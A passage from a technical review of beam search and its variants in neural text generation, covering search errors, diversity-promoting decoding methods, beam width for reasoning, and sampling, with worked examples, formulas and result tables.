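
Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, looked for a cause that would explain more than short outputs. In all three text-generation tasks they studied, wider beams found more probable but lower-scoring texts. These texts tended to have a very improbable token near the start, followed by probable ones. The empty translation is the extreme case, since its only token is an improbable end token. Copies plausibly fit too, because each further copied word is probable once the first few are in place.

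Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, explain why narrow beams avoid such texts. They define the surprisal of a token as its negative log-probability, $u_t$, and penalise every step where a text departs from the least surprising token:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y) - \lambda \sum_t \Big(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\Big)^2$$

As λ grows without limit, greedy decoding produces the text with the best score. A similar result holds for wider beams, with a penalty on the whole set of prefixes.

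In the small tree from the start of the report, Ax is the greedy text and has no penalty, so it scores −1.43. Bx scores −1.02 before the penalty, but its first token is 0.41 nats more surprising than A, which gives it a penalty of 0.16λ. Ax therefore scores higher once λ is above about 2.5. The empty translation has a much larger penalty of 41λ, because its end token is 6.4 nats more surprising than the most probable first token, which has a probability of 0.6. If every token in the 20-token translation is the most probable one at its step, a λ of 0.1 is enough for that translation to score higher than the empty one.

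Meister and colleagues connect this with the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that people prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. For example, the optional "that" in "the family that you cook for" spreads out what the next words would otherwise convey all at once. In their translation tests, BLEU correlated strongly with how evenly surprisal was spread. The better evidence that evenness makes text good is that exact search with a moderate penalty did about as well as beam search, and that such penalties reduced the loss of quality at larger beams. The theorems alone don't show this, since a large enough penalty will force any search to make the locally best choice.

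### When the most probable text is bad but the model is right

Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, argues that the most probable text can be bad without any error in the model. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads, which is about 26 times as probable as any particular sequence of 12 heads and 8 tails. Yet 20 heads is very untypical of the coin, and a perfect model of it would rank the sequences the same way.

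The same can happen with text. If one training sentence in a thousand had an empty translation by mistake, the correct probability for an empty translation would be 0.001. A long sentence can have many thousands of good translations, each with a probability below 0.001, so the empty one would be the most probable single output even though real translations together have 99.9 percent of the probability.

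If this is right, the problem should be worst where many different outputs are possible. Yoshida ran exact search on 1,000 prompts with the language model LLaMA-7B and two versions of it trained to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. For the two trained versions, the empty reply tended to be the most probable one only on prompts that allowed a wide range of replies. Inflection is at the other extreme, because the model writes a form of a word, such as its past tense, and there is usually one right answer. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) found that larger beams did not lower scores on this task.

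### Differences between tasks

*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compared greedy decoding and beams of 5 and 10 on several tasks. For dialogue and summaries, five people rated each of 200 outputs per method on an 8-point scale. For stories, the table gives the share of texts that ended by repeating the same phrase in a loop.

| Task and measure | Greedy | Beam of 5 | Beam of 10 |
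|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, human rating | 4.66 | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| News summaries, human rating | 3.67 | 5.24 | 5.18 |
| German to English, BLEU | 40.1 | 41.0 | 41.2 |
| English to German, BLEU | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Stories from small GPT-2, looping | 95.7% | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Stories from medium GPT-2, looping | 98.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% |

Widening the beam from 5 to 10 changed little on any task. The choice between greedy decoding and beam search mattered much more for summaries, and no beam size was usable for stories. Plain sampling looped in about 0.2 percent of the stories.

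High-probability outputs tended to be good in translation and summarization, but in story generation they were poor over much of the probability range. Length bias also varied by task. Every method except plain sampling produced translations of about the right length, while beam search showed opposite length trends in dialogue and summarization. In story generation, ordinary beam search produced rather short texts and greedy decoding produced very long ones. Findings about beam size in translation therefore don't carry over to other tasks.

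### Results for 124 languages

Most of the early translation studies covered a few widely used languages. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (February 2026), Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza translated 997 English sentences into 124 languages with beams of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their main model was NLLB-200, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters. They scored the results with chrF++, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a human one.

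On average, quality rose with beam size. Roughly half of the languages did best at a beam size of 7, and the rest peaked earlier. Hirak and colleagues plot a curve for each language but give no table of the best sizes. Some of the variation in best size may be noise, since one of four scores on the same sentences will sometimes be highest by chance. The largest beam size tested was 7, so the study can't show where quality starts to fall for the languages that were still improving.

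They then added six source languages and tried to predict the gains in translation probability and quality from widening the beam from 1 to 7 for 364 language pairs. The predictors were the source language, how much text in the target language exists online, whether the two languages share a script, how closely they are related, and features of the target language's grammar. Together, these explained 53 percent of the variation in the probability gain but only 9 percent of the variation in the quality gain.

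For target languages with little text online, widening the beam raised the output's probability more than for other languages but improved its quality less. Model errors would produce this pattern, because the wider search finds texts that the model rates as more probable but readers don't prefer. Languages that put the main word of a phrase last, and those with many word forms, also gained more probability without a significant gain in quality. With Tower+, a newer model based on a general language model, the probability gains were larger for languages outside the 22 it was trained to translate, but the quality gains were again not significantly different.

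### A wider beam that repaired cut-off words

A wider beam can also prevent truncation. Mercado-Campos and Palmer (2026), in *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT*, built a translator between Spanish and the Nawatl of Santa Ana Tlacotenco, in Mexico City. With a beam of 4, the system sometimes stopped partway through a word on very short inputs, such as when the correct output was "nimitstlasohkamate". They first suspected that storing the model's weights at reduced precision caused the fault, but it appeared at every precision they tried. A beam of 8 removed it from their set of short test phrases, and each request still took 1.8 to 2.6 seconds.

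Mercado-Campos and Palmer explain that the wider beam kept the complete word long enough for its score to overtake that of the cut-off version. Under plain log-probability, this can't happen if the complete word simply continues the cut-off one. Greedy decoding stops only when the end token is more probable than any other next token, so the cut-off text is more probable than any longer text that continues it. The complete word must therefore have started with different tokens, or length normalisation must have raised its score. Mercado-Campos and Palmer list length normalisation and the stopping rule among the things that affect the fault. They don't report overall translation scores for the two beam sizes, so the wider beam may have made other translations worse.

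### Beams that hold reasoning steps

When a language model solves a problem in steps, a beam can hold partial solutions, and a separate scorer can decide which to keep. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, by Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (March 2026), estimates how wide such a beam should be. In their setup, the model writes k possible next steps, each about a paragraph long, for each of the k partial solutions in the beam. The scorer rates all n = k² candidates and keeps the best k.

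As in the earlier example with a noisy scorer, one candidate is correct, and the luckiest of the n − 1 incorrect ones gets a boost of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The correct candidate stays ahead on average if the gap Δ between its quality and that of the others is larger than this boost:

$$\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

Dividing by σ, squaring and taking exponentials gives the largest useful pool:

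$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The largest useful beam is the square root of this, rounded down. The formula for the boost is accurate only for large pools. For 15 incorrect candidates it gives 2.33σ, while a more precise formula in the same study gives 1.77σ. The last column below uses the more precise formula.

| Gap divided by noise | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam | Beam with the more precise boost |
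|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | 20 |

Because the gap-to-noise ratio is squared inside an exponential, a slightly better scorer allows a much wider beam.

Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One was perplexity, which here measures how probable the model finds its own solution so far. The other was Math-Shepherd, a separate model trained to judge whether a step is correct. The table shows the percentage of questions each model solved:

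| Model | Perplexity, beam of 1 | Perplexity, beam of 4 | Trained scorer, beam of 1 | Trained scorer, beam of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With perplexity, Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral lost 3.9. With the trained scorer, all three models gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. The standard errors are large, at 3.4 points for Llama's 54.3 and 2.7 for Mistral's 38.5, so the two losses could be due to chance. The difference between the scorers is more reliable because it has the same direction in all three models.

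The experiment doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure the gap or the noise. They inferred from the results that the largest useful beam was 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the trained scorer. They stopped at 4 because one run on one subject already took about a week on a single GPU.

### One correct candidate and independent noise

The formula predicts that wide beams do harm because it assumes that only one candidate is correct, however large the pool. If every candidate instead has the same chance of being correct, a larger pool still raises the top score, and with this kind of noise a higher top score is more likely to belong to a correct candidate. A larger pool can therefore only improve the top choice, as long as correct steps score higher on average.

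Choosing the candidate with the best score helps even when only one candidate is correct. When the gap equals the noise, the formula allows no search, but the correct candidate would still rank first in a pool of 16 about 26 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick. Dalal and colleagues describe their limit as a lower bound on the safe beam size.

If perplexity did lower accuracy, the more likely reason is that it scores some wrong steps better than correct ones, which makes the gap negative. A wider beam then finds more of these steps, just as a wide beam in translation finds the empty text. In 25 questions that a beam of 1 got right and a beam of 4 got wrong, the wrong solution consistently had the better perplexity score. This fits the explanation, but the researchers picked these questions because the wider beam had failed on them, and they don't show cases where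 only the wider beam succeeded.

They also assume that the noise is independent, because the model samples each candidate separately. However, a scorer is likely to make similar mistakes on similar steps, as checking programs do on answers to the same problem. Noise shared by all the candidates shifts every score equally, so it does not affect their ranking. With a correlation of 0.5, the σ² in the formula is halved, and a gap-to-noise ratio of 2.33 would allow a beam of 15 instead of 4. Shared noise does harm if it raises the scores of only the incorrect candidates, because the scorer then again favours wrong steps.

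Dalal and colleagues suggest checking the margin between the two best scores on a small trial run. With perplexity as the scorer on a set of biology questions, 44.3 percent of 2,770 selections had a margin below 0.1. A small margin may mean that the scorer gives good and bad steps similar scores, or that the top two are near-copies, in which case the choice between them hardly matters.

### A guarantee for wider beams

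He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, reach a more favourable result in a different setting. Their beam search works token by token and ranks prefixes by the model's own probabilities, which it estimates by drawing N samples at each prefix. A reward model, a program that scores finished answers, makes the final choice. They split the expected loss into a search error and an error from the reward model. The part of the search error that comes from pruning is at most

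$$\frac{2C}{b}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\kappa^2 N}{48\,C}\right)$$

where b is the beam size, C is 1 divided by the lowest probability that the model gives to any token of the best answer, and κ measures how far that answer stays ahead of its rivals. Doubling the beam halves this limit. The reward model's part contains neither b nor N, so a wider beam doesn't reduce it.

The guarantee covers a modified beam search that discards tokens that appear too rarely in the samples, because rare tokens drawn by luck can displace the right prefix. He and colleagues construct a case where ordinary beam search loses the best answer at least half the time unless N, the number of samples per prefix, is larger than C²/16. If every correct token has a probability of 1 in 50, C is 50 and N must exceed 156. With the filter, the required number of samples grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C². It also grows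 only polynomially with the length of the answer, whereas the guarantees for picking the best of many complete answers can require exponentially more samples as answers get longer.

The guarantee also assumes that, at every length, the opening of the best answer is more probable than any other opening. Under this assumption, greedy decoding would find the best answer if the probabilities were known exactly, so a wider beam only makes up for errors in estimating them. Empty translations break the assumption, since ending immediately is more probable than most long openings of a good translation. Perplexity is also computed from the model's own probabilities, and it did not help any of the three models in Dalal and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the assumption often fails for reasoning steps too.

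## Changing the search so that candidates differ

Ordinary beam search scores each prefix separately, so ten versions of one text can fill a beam of ten. Researchers have tried many ways to change how the search chooses which prefixes to keep. Some methods lower the score of a prefix that resembles others, and some reserve places in the beam for different kinds of prefix. None of these methods requires retraining the model.

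### Diverse beam search

Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, divide the beam into G groups of equal size. At every step, the program goes through the groups in order:

1. Extend the first group as in ordinary beam search, with a beam of B/G.
2. Score the second group's extensions in the usual way, then subtract a penalty for each prefix in the first group that has just added the same token.
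3. Keep the best B/G extensions. They compete only with extensions in their own group.
4. Do the same for the remaining groups, counting the tokens that all earlier groups have just added.

If group g extends the prefix y with the token w, the score is

$$\text{score}_g(y,w) = \log P(y,w) - \lambda \sum_{h=1}^{g-1} c_h(w)$$

where $c_h(w)$ is the number of prefixes in group h that added w at this step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Comparing texts position by position in this way gives the Hamming distance, so researchers call it a Hamming penalty.

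On the small tree, with beam size B = 2 and G = 2 groups, each group holds one prefix. The first group decodes greedily and starts with A. For the second group, with λ = 0.5, A scores −0.51 − 0.5 = −1.01 and B scores −0.92, so this group starts with B. At the next step, the first group adds x to make Ax. The penalty for repeating x lowers the score of Bx by 0.5 to −1.52, which is still higher than −3.22 for By, so the search returns Ax and Bx.

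Other values of λ give different lists:

| λ | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Ax | Ax |
| 0.13 to 0.41 | Ax | Ay |
| 0.41 to 2.20 | Ax | Bx |
| Above 2.20 | Ax | By |

A weak penalty leaves the same text in the list twice, which ordinary beam search never does. With a very strong penalty, the search rejects Bx because Ax also has x in second place, even though the two texts already differ in their first token, and returns By, the least probable text in the tree. Vijayakumar and colleagues also tried a penalty that fades once two texts have diverged, and penalties on repeated n-grams and on words with similar embeddings. All of them beat ordinary beam search, but the simple Hamming penalty found the best captions.

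The number of groups, G, determines how widely the search explores. G = 1 is ordinary beam search. With G = B, every group is a greedy search with penalties. This setting gave the best results, so Vijayakumar and colleagues used it for most of their tests. They tuned λ on separate data and found that values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked for most tasks. Much higher values produced ungrammatical text.

Penalties add up across groups, so the method can keep a text that a wide ordinary beam drops. Suppose text B from the earlier example is 2 nats behind text A entirely because of its first word. With ten groups and λ = 0.6, the first four groups start like text A, because even the fourth group's penalty for doing so is only 1.8 nats. The fifth group's penalty would be 2.4 nats, so it starts like text B. No version of text A competes with text B inside that group, so text B stays in the list, whereas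 an ordinary beam of 100 dropped it.

The model still runs on B prefixes per step, but each group has to wait for the earlier groups' choices. If each group runs one step behind the previous one, ten groups generating 50 tokens each need about 60 rounds instead of 500.

### Captions for photographs

Vijayakumar and colleagues used a beam size of 20 to generate 20 captions for each photograph in COCO, a standard image collection. They scored the captions with SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human captions.

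| Score | Ordinary beam search | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE, top caption | 16.27 | 16.78 |
| SPICE, best of 5 | 22.96 | 23.08 |
| SPICE, best of 10 | 25.14 | 26.08 |
| SPICE, best of 20 | 27.34 | 28.09 |
| Distinct 4-grams | 5.67 | 13.44 |

The distinct 4-gram score more than doubled, but the best caption in the list improved by only 0.75 points, or 3 percent. Most of the added variety therefore didn't bring the list closer to what people had written. The scale of the 4-gram score is also unclear. The paper defines it as distinct 4-grams divided by words, which can't exceed 1, so only the ratio between the methods is usable.

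On a second image collection, PASCAL-50S, diverse beam search also found more probable top captions than an ordinary beam of the same size, with an average log-probability of −6.53 compared with −6.91. It therefore made fewer or smaller search errors there, even though it did not select text by probability alone.

People preferred the captions from diverse beam search 60 percent of the time. Vijayakumar and colleagues sorted 1,000 photographs by how long people took to find an object in them, and counted a win when at least three of five judges preferred the diverse captions. The method won on 50.5 percent of the 481 simplest images, 69.9 percent of the 409 average ones and 83.6 percent of the 110 most complex. There are few ways to describe a simple image, such as a close-up of a cat, so a varied list of captions is of little use there.

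### Limiting how many survivors share a parent

Li and colleagues change the scores without using groups. Their program ranks the extensions of each prefix from most to least probable and subtracts γ times the rank from each extension's score, so the best extension loses γ and the second loses 2γ. If the beam holds "he" and "it", the search may keep "it is" over "he has" even though "it is" is less probable, because "it is" ranks first among the extensions of "it" and "he has" ranks second among those of "he".

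In the earlier example, one prefix was 3 nats ahead and filled a beam of 10 with its own extensions. Suppose its tenth extension adds a token with a probability of 5 percent, which lowers its score by 3 nats. With γ = 0.5, the penalty lowers the score by another 5 nats. The penalty on the second prefix's best extension is only 0.5 nats, so that extension replaces the first prefix's tenth as long as its token has a probability above about 1 percent.

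Li and colleagues tested this on film dialogue with a beam of 10. For replies to randomly chosen lines, the BLEU score rose from 1.30 to 1.42 with the top reply, and from 1.88 to 2.21 when a reranker chose the reply. For long replies, the reranked score rose 44 percent, from 1.17 to 1.68. These scores are out of 100, so the replies had almost nothing in common with the real film lines under either method, and BLEU is a poor measure of their quality. The human ratings are better evidence. Li and colleagues also trained a version that picks γ for each input, and judges preferred its replies in 62 percent of 200 comparisons and those from ordinary beam search in 16 percent.

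A simpler rule keeps at most g extensions of each prefix. With a beam of 10 and g = 3, the 10 candidates kept must come from at least four different prefixes, but those prefixes can be nearly identical. In the text A example, each place where the wording can vary has two possible words, so no prefix has more than two good extensions and a cap of three has no effect.

### Repeating the search and clustering the beam

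Iterative beam search, which Kulikov and colleagues proposed in 2018, runs the search several times, and later runs cannot produce any prefix that an earlier run explored. If the beam size is 10, the second run starts with the 11th to 20th most probable first tokens, the third with the 21st to 30th, and so on. This guarantees different openings, but each run starts with less probable tokens than the one before.

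Clustered beam search, from Tam and colleagues (2019), groups prefixes by meaning. At each step it takes the best 2B extensions, turns each into an embedding, and sorts the embeddings into c clusters. It then keeps the best B/c extensions from every cluster. With B = 10 and c = 5, it keeps two from each. If a cluster has too few members, the search fills the gap with the best remaining extensions.

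### Choosing the survivors as a set

Meister, Forster and Cotterell (2021), in *Determinantal Beam Search*, score whole sets of extensions instead of single ones. The program looks for the set Y of B extensions with the highest

$$\log\det(D_Y + w\,K_Y)$$

Here D is a table with the extensions' probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, K holds the similarity of each pair, and w sets the weight of similarity. For two extensions with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and similarity s, where each text has a similarity of 1 to itself, the determinant is

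$$(p_1+w)(p_2+w) - (ws)^2$$

so a high similarity lowers the score of the pair. Suppose "the bank is shut" has a probability of 0.30, "the bank is closed" 0.28, and "they have closed already" 0.20. Let the first two have a similarity of 0.95, and the first and third 0.1. With w = 0.1, the near-copies score 0.143 and the more varied pair 0.120, so the near-copies win. With w = 0.5 the scores are 0.398 and 0.558, and the varied pair wins. The switch happens at about w = 0.21. With w = 0, the method is ordinary beam search.

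Finding the best set exactly takes too long, so the program builds it greedily, one extension at a time. Meister and colleagues measured similarity by the word sequences that two texts share, allowing gaps. They translated news from German to English and from English to French with sets of up to 20 candidates, and compared methods at similar BLEU scores. From German to English, an average of 19 percent of the n-grams in a set of 20 were distinct with determinantal beam search, compared with 16 percent for both ordinary and diverse beam search. From English to French, the shares were 18, 16 and 15 percent, in the same order.

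Diverse beam search also returns duplicates in their examples, as it did on the small tree. With a beam of five and λ = 0.4, four of its five translations of one German sentence were "But telling the truth is not a crime."

Unless the program rescales the probabilities, a fixed w counts for more as a text grows, because the text's probability shrinks with each token while similarities stay on the same scale. A prefix of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each has a total probability of about 0.00004, which is tiny next to a w of 0.1. The search then ends up choosing texts almost entirely for being different.

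### Random beams without duplicates

Stochastic beam search, which Kool and colleagues introduced in 2019, draws several texts at random while making sure that no text comes up twice. It adds random noise to each text's log-probability and keeps the B texts with the highest totals:

$$\log P(y) - \ln(-\ln u)$$

where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. This gives the same result as drawing texts one at a time and removing each from the pool. On the small tree, Bx comes first 36 percent of the time. The remaining texts then share a probability of 0.64, so Ax comes second in 0.24/0.64 = 37.5 percent of those cases.

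The program can avoid adding noise to every possible text by drawing the noise for a prefix first, then setting the noise for its extensions so that the highest total among them equals the prefix's total. If B other prefixes have higher totals, each of them leads to a text with a higher total than any text that starts with the dropped prefix. Pruning therefore never removes any of the B texts with the highest totals, which ordinary beam search doesn't guarantee.

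In *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, Ryoma Sato (2026) points out that sampling without replacement can still produce sequences with the same meaning, and that modified beam searches generally do not guarantee a diverse final list.

### Merging paths into a lattice

Xu and colleagues keep the near-copies but store them in little space. When two prefixes of similar length end in the same four tokens, their program joins them, on the assumption that the same continuations will suit both. The result is a lattice, a graph in which many texts share the same stretches of words. A lattice needs only ten extra words to hold the 1,024 versions of text A if enough identical words separate the places where a word can be replaced. The program can then use its model runs on other texts.

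They also replaced the step-by-step beam with a best-first search, which extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix anywhere in the tree and then completes it greedily. This avoids running the model on prefixes that it later discards. On 100 news articles, with about the same number of model runs for every method, they obtained:

| Method | Summaries per article | Self-BLEU | ROUGE-2, best summary | ROUGE-2, average | Grammar errors per 100 tokens |
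|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam of 20 | 20 | 87 | 26.3 | 17.7 | 0.3 |
| Diverse beam search | 19 | 79 | 25.5 | 15.9 | 0.5 |
| Best-first search | 30 | 68 | 30.1 | 15.6 | 0.4 |
| Best-first with merging | 7,758 | 65 | 35.8 | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Best-first with more merging | 95,744 | 53 | 36.8 | 13.2 | 1.4 |

ROUGE-2 measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a human one. By this measure, the merged lattices contain much better summaries than the beam does, and better ones than even a beam search with four times the computation. But picking the best of thousands requires a program that can recognize it, and the average summary got worse with each extra step. Some merges also produce errors, such as a path through a list of health workers that reads "GPs, nurses and nurses".

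### A comparison on 100 dialogue prompts

For most of these methods, the people who proposed them reported favourable results. Ippolito and colleagues compared several of them on the same models. For dialogue, they used a recurrent network trained on film subtitles and gave it 100 lines from film scripts. Each method returned ten replies per line. Three people judged whether each reply was fluent, adequate as a response and interesting, so each method received 3,000 judgments. The table gives the share of "yes" answers and the number of distinct word pairs divided by the number of words.

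| Method | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual film line | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.636 | |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.758 | 0.399 | 0.388 | 0.80 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.0 | 0.550 | 0.303 | 0.386 | 0.87 |
| Sampling from the top 10 tokens | 0.745 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary beam of 10 | 0.950 | 0.621 | 0.336 | 0.45 |
| At most 3 extensions per prefix | 0.942 | 0.603 | 0.346 | 0.46 |
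| Iterative, 5 runs | 0.903 | 0.520 | 0.335 | 0.74 |
| Hamming penalty, λ = 0.8 | 0.923 | 0.599 | 0.366 | 0.37 |
| Clustered, 5 clusters | 0.936 | 0.582 | 0.381 | 0.46 |
| Random noise in the network | 0.942 | 0.604 | 0.335 | 0.44 |
| Beam of 100, ten most probable | 0.964 | 0.611 | 0.332 | 0.61 |
| Beam of 100, ten from clusters | 0.944 | 0.599 | 0.346 | 0.70 |
| 100 samples, ten most probable | 0.922 | 0.548 | 0.347 | 0.68 |
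| 100 samples, ten from clusters | 0.852 | 0.494 | 0.372 | 0.76 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 gave far more varied replies than ordinary beam search (0.80 against 0.45), but people found far fewer of them adequate (0.399 against 0.621). Across the methods, fluency and adequacy fell as diversity rose, and interest did not increase. This suggests that counting distinct word pairs misses what people find interesting.

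The beam search replies scored highly partly because they were bland. Judges found them more fluent than the real film lines. Typical replies, such as "What do you mean?" and "I don't know what to say," suit almost any line.

Iterative beam search was the only modified search with a beam of 10 that was much more diverse, and it lost adequacy. Capping extensions and adding noise had little effect. Clustered beam search raised interest from 0.336 to 0.381 but did not increase distinct word pairs, perhaps because its clusters separate candidates by meaning, while the score counts words.

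Searching with a wide beam and then keeping only a few replies worked better. Taking the ten most probable replies from a beam of 100 raised the diversity score to 0.61 and left fluency and adequacy almost unchanged. Choosing the ten by clustering raised the score to 0.70. This method turns each of the 100 finished replies into an embedding, sorts them into clusters, and drops clusters with one or two members, which tend to hold the worst replies. It keeps the most probable reply from each remaining cluster, then takes a second reply from each, starting with the largest clusters, until it has ten.

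The gain from the beam of 100 is surprising when the program simply keeps the ten most probable replies, since those are usually near-copies. Length may explain it, because wider beams tend to find shorter texts, and ten short stock phrases repeat fewer words than ten long variants of one sentence. The published examples fit this explanation, but Ippolito and colleagues don't report reply lengths.

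The wide search also takes about ten times the computation, so they recommend generating the 100 candidates by sampling. In their dialogue results, though, clustering 100 samples gave a lower adequacy (0.494) than clustering a beam of 100 (0.599).

On 5,000 photographs, the differences between methods were much smaller. SPICE here runs from 0 to 1:

| Method | SPICE, average of ten | SPICE, best of ten | Distinct word pairs |
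|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.170 | 0.278 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary beam of 10 | 0.194 | 0.283 | 0.26 |
| Hamming penalty, λ = 0.8 | 0.194 | 0.282 | 0.27 |
| Clustered, 5 clusters | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.28 |
| Beam of 100, ten most probable | 0.188 | 0.279 | 0.31 |
| Beam of 100, ten from clusters | 0.186 | 0.288 | 0.38 |

The score of the best caption in the list varied little between methods, from 0.278 to 0.288. Clustering a beam of 100 scored highest, but only 0.005 above the ordinary beam.

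### Why the Hamming penalty worked in 2016 and not in 2019

Vijayakumar and colleagues used the Hamming penalty to more than double the number of distinct 4-grams. In the 2019 comparison, the same kind of penalty lowered the score for distinct word pairs in dialogue from 0.45 to 0.37 and left the score for captions almost unchanged. The task can't fully explain the different results, since both studies captioned COCO photographs.

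The most likely reason is that the 2019 version had no groups. As Ippolito and colleagues describe it, all ten places belong to one beam, and an extension loses points for sharing tokens with the prefixes that survived the previous step. If those prefixes are near-copies, every extension shares about the same number of tokens with them, so the penalty lowers all the scores by nearly the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The penalty also doesn't compare the new extensions with each other, and the highest-scoring family of similar texts can fill every place in the beam.

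The settings also differed. Vijayakumar and colleagues tuned λ for each task and returned 20 captions, while Ippolito and colleagues used λ = 0.8 for both tasks and returned ten texts. Ippolito and colleagues say that some of the differences they found may come from the settings they took from the original papers.

Xu and colleagues' test on news summaries supports the 2016 finding that diverse beam search increases variety, but not that it improves the best candidate. Diverse beam search produced 91 distinct word pairs per article, about 50 percent more than ordinary beam search, but the best summary in its list was slightly worse. The best candidate was also worse in Chinese-to-English translation, where its score fell from 32.2 to 29.7 BLEU.

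### Tests with recent models

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) contains the most recent comparison. It proposes PoolDPP, a way to pick a varied set from a pool of samples, and tests two modified beam searches on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, asking for ten continuations of each of 50 web texts. It measures quality by the average log-probability of a continuation, and diversity of meaning by the logarithm of the determinant of the table of embedding similarities. For two texts with similarity s, this logarithm is ln(1 − s²), which is −2.55 for near-copies with s = 0.96, −0.45 for texts with s = 0.6, and 0 for unrelated texts.

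| Method | Quality (nats) | Diversity of meaning | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse beam search | −15.0 | −15.1 | 0.58 |
| Determinantal beam search | −161.8 | −5.2 | 0.87 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.6 | −39.6 | −8.4 | 0.83 |
| PoolDPP, most varied set | −34.4 | −4.4 | 0.89 |

Diverse beam search kept quality high but had the lowest diversity on both measures. Determinantal beam search was more diverse than sampling, but its quality collapsed. In continuations of about 50 tokens, the average token had a probability of 0.74 under diverse beam search, 0.45 under sampling and only 0.04 under determinantal beam search. On a trial set of eight prompts, no combination of similarity weight and temperature, even with smaller weights, matched plain sampling on both quality and diversity. The study attributes this to the similarity measure, which compares word sequences rather than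 meaning. A fixed w also has more influence in longer texts, which may contribute.

The table has no row for ordinary beam search, so it doesn't show whether diverse beam search improved on it. Quality here means only that the text is probable under the model, which is what beam search is designed to find.

Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report better results for diverse beam search in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*. They tested Qwen-2.5-3B on nine question-answering, reasoning and translation tests and measured how often a list contained at least one correct answer, which is the same as Certainty. Diverse beam search was often the second-best method, close behind their own in translation.

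The SemDiD method also searches in groups but compares the texts' embeddings instead of their words. The first group uses greedy decoding. Each of the others receives a random direction in the embedding space, at right angles to the rest, and favours prefixes that move in that direction. As the texts grow, the search gradually switches to penalising prefixes that come close to another group's text. It also discards any prefix whose quality score falls too far below that of the greedy group. When SemDiD generated 25 answers per question, at least one was correct for 98.1 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 82.4 percent of the science questions in ARC-Challenge.

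The two studies don't contradict each other about diverse beam search, because they measured different things. Two solutions can have nearly identical wording but reach different answers, for example if one adds where the other subtracts. This also fits the results for Blender, where diverse beam search nearly always put an acceptable reply in the list. A penalty on repeated words seems to be enough to produce lists that mix right and wrong candidates, even when the texts remain much alike.

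The studies disagree about determinantal beam search. Shi and colleagues found that it was a better source of answers for training models than independent sampling. In the PoolDPP study, ten answers from it included a correct one for 82.0 percent of 50 GSM8K problems, against 92.5 percent for ten samples. Stochastic beam search did best, at 93.8 percent, though its lead over sampling was less than one problem in 50. Its ten answers contained 2.9 different final answers on average, compared with 1.5 for sampling.

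## Sampling instead of searching, and retraining the model

Every kind of beam search compares prefixes and drops the weaker ones. Sampling draws each text separately, so one strong prefix can't crowd out the rest. Sampling makes the list more varied, but only further training changes the probability the model gives to bad replies.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Suppose a model is choosing the next word of a sentence. Four words would fit, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. Another 1,000 words would make no sense. Each has a probability of 0.00005, but together they have 0.05.

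Sampling at a temperature of T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_{v} p(v)^{1/T}}$$

Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps all four suitable words, because the probabilities of the first three add up to only 0.87. It then rescales all four so that they sum to 1.

| Next word | Plain sampling | T = 0.5 | T = 1.5 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
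|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Third | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| The 1,000 unsuitable words together | 0.05 | under 0.0001 | 0.48 | 0 |

Plain sampling picks an unsuitable word 5 percent of the time, so a text of 20 words chosen this way has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one. A low temperature prevents this but makes the first word dominate. A high temperature evens out the probabilities of the four good words, but it raises those of the unsuitable words much more.

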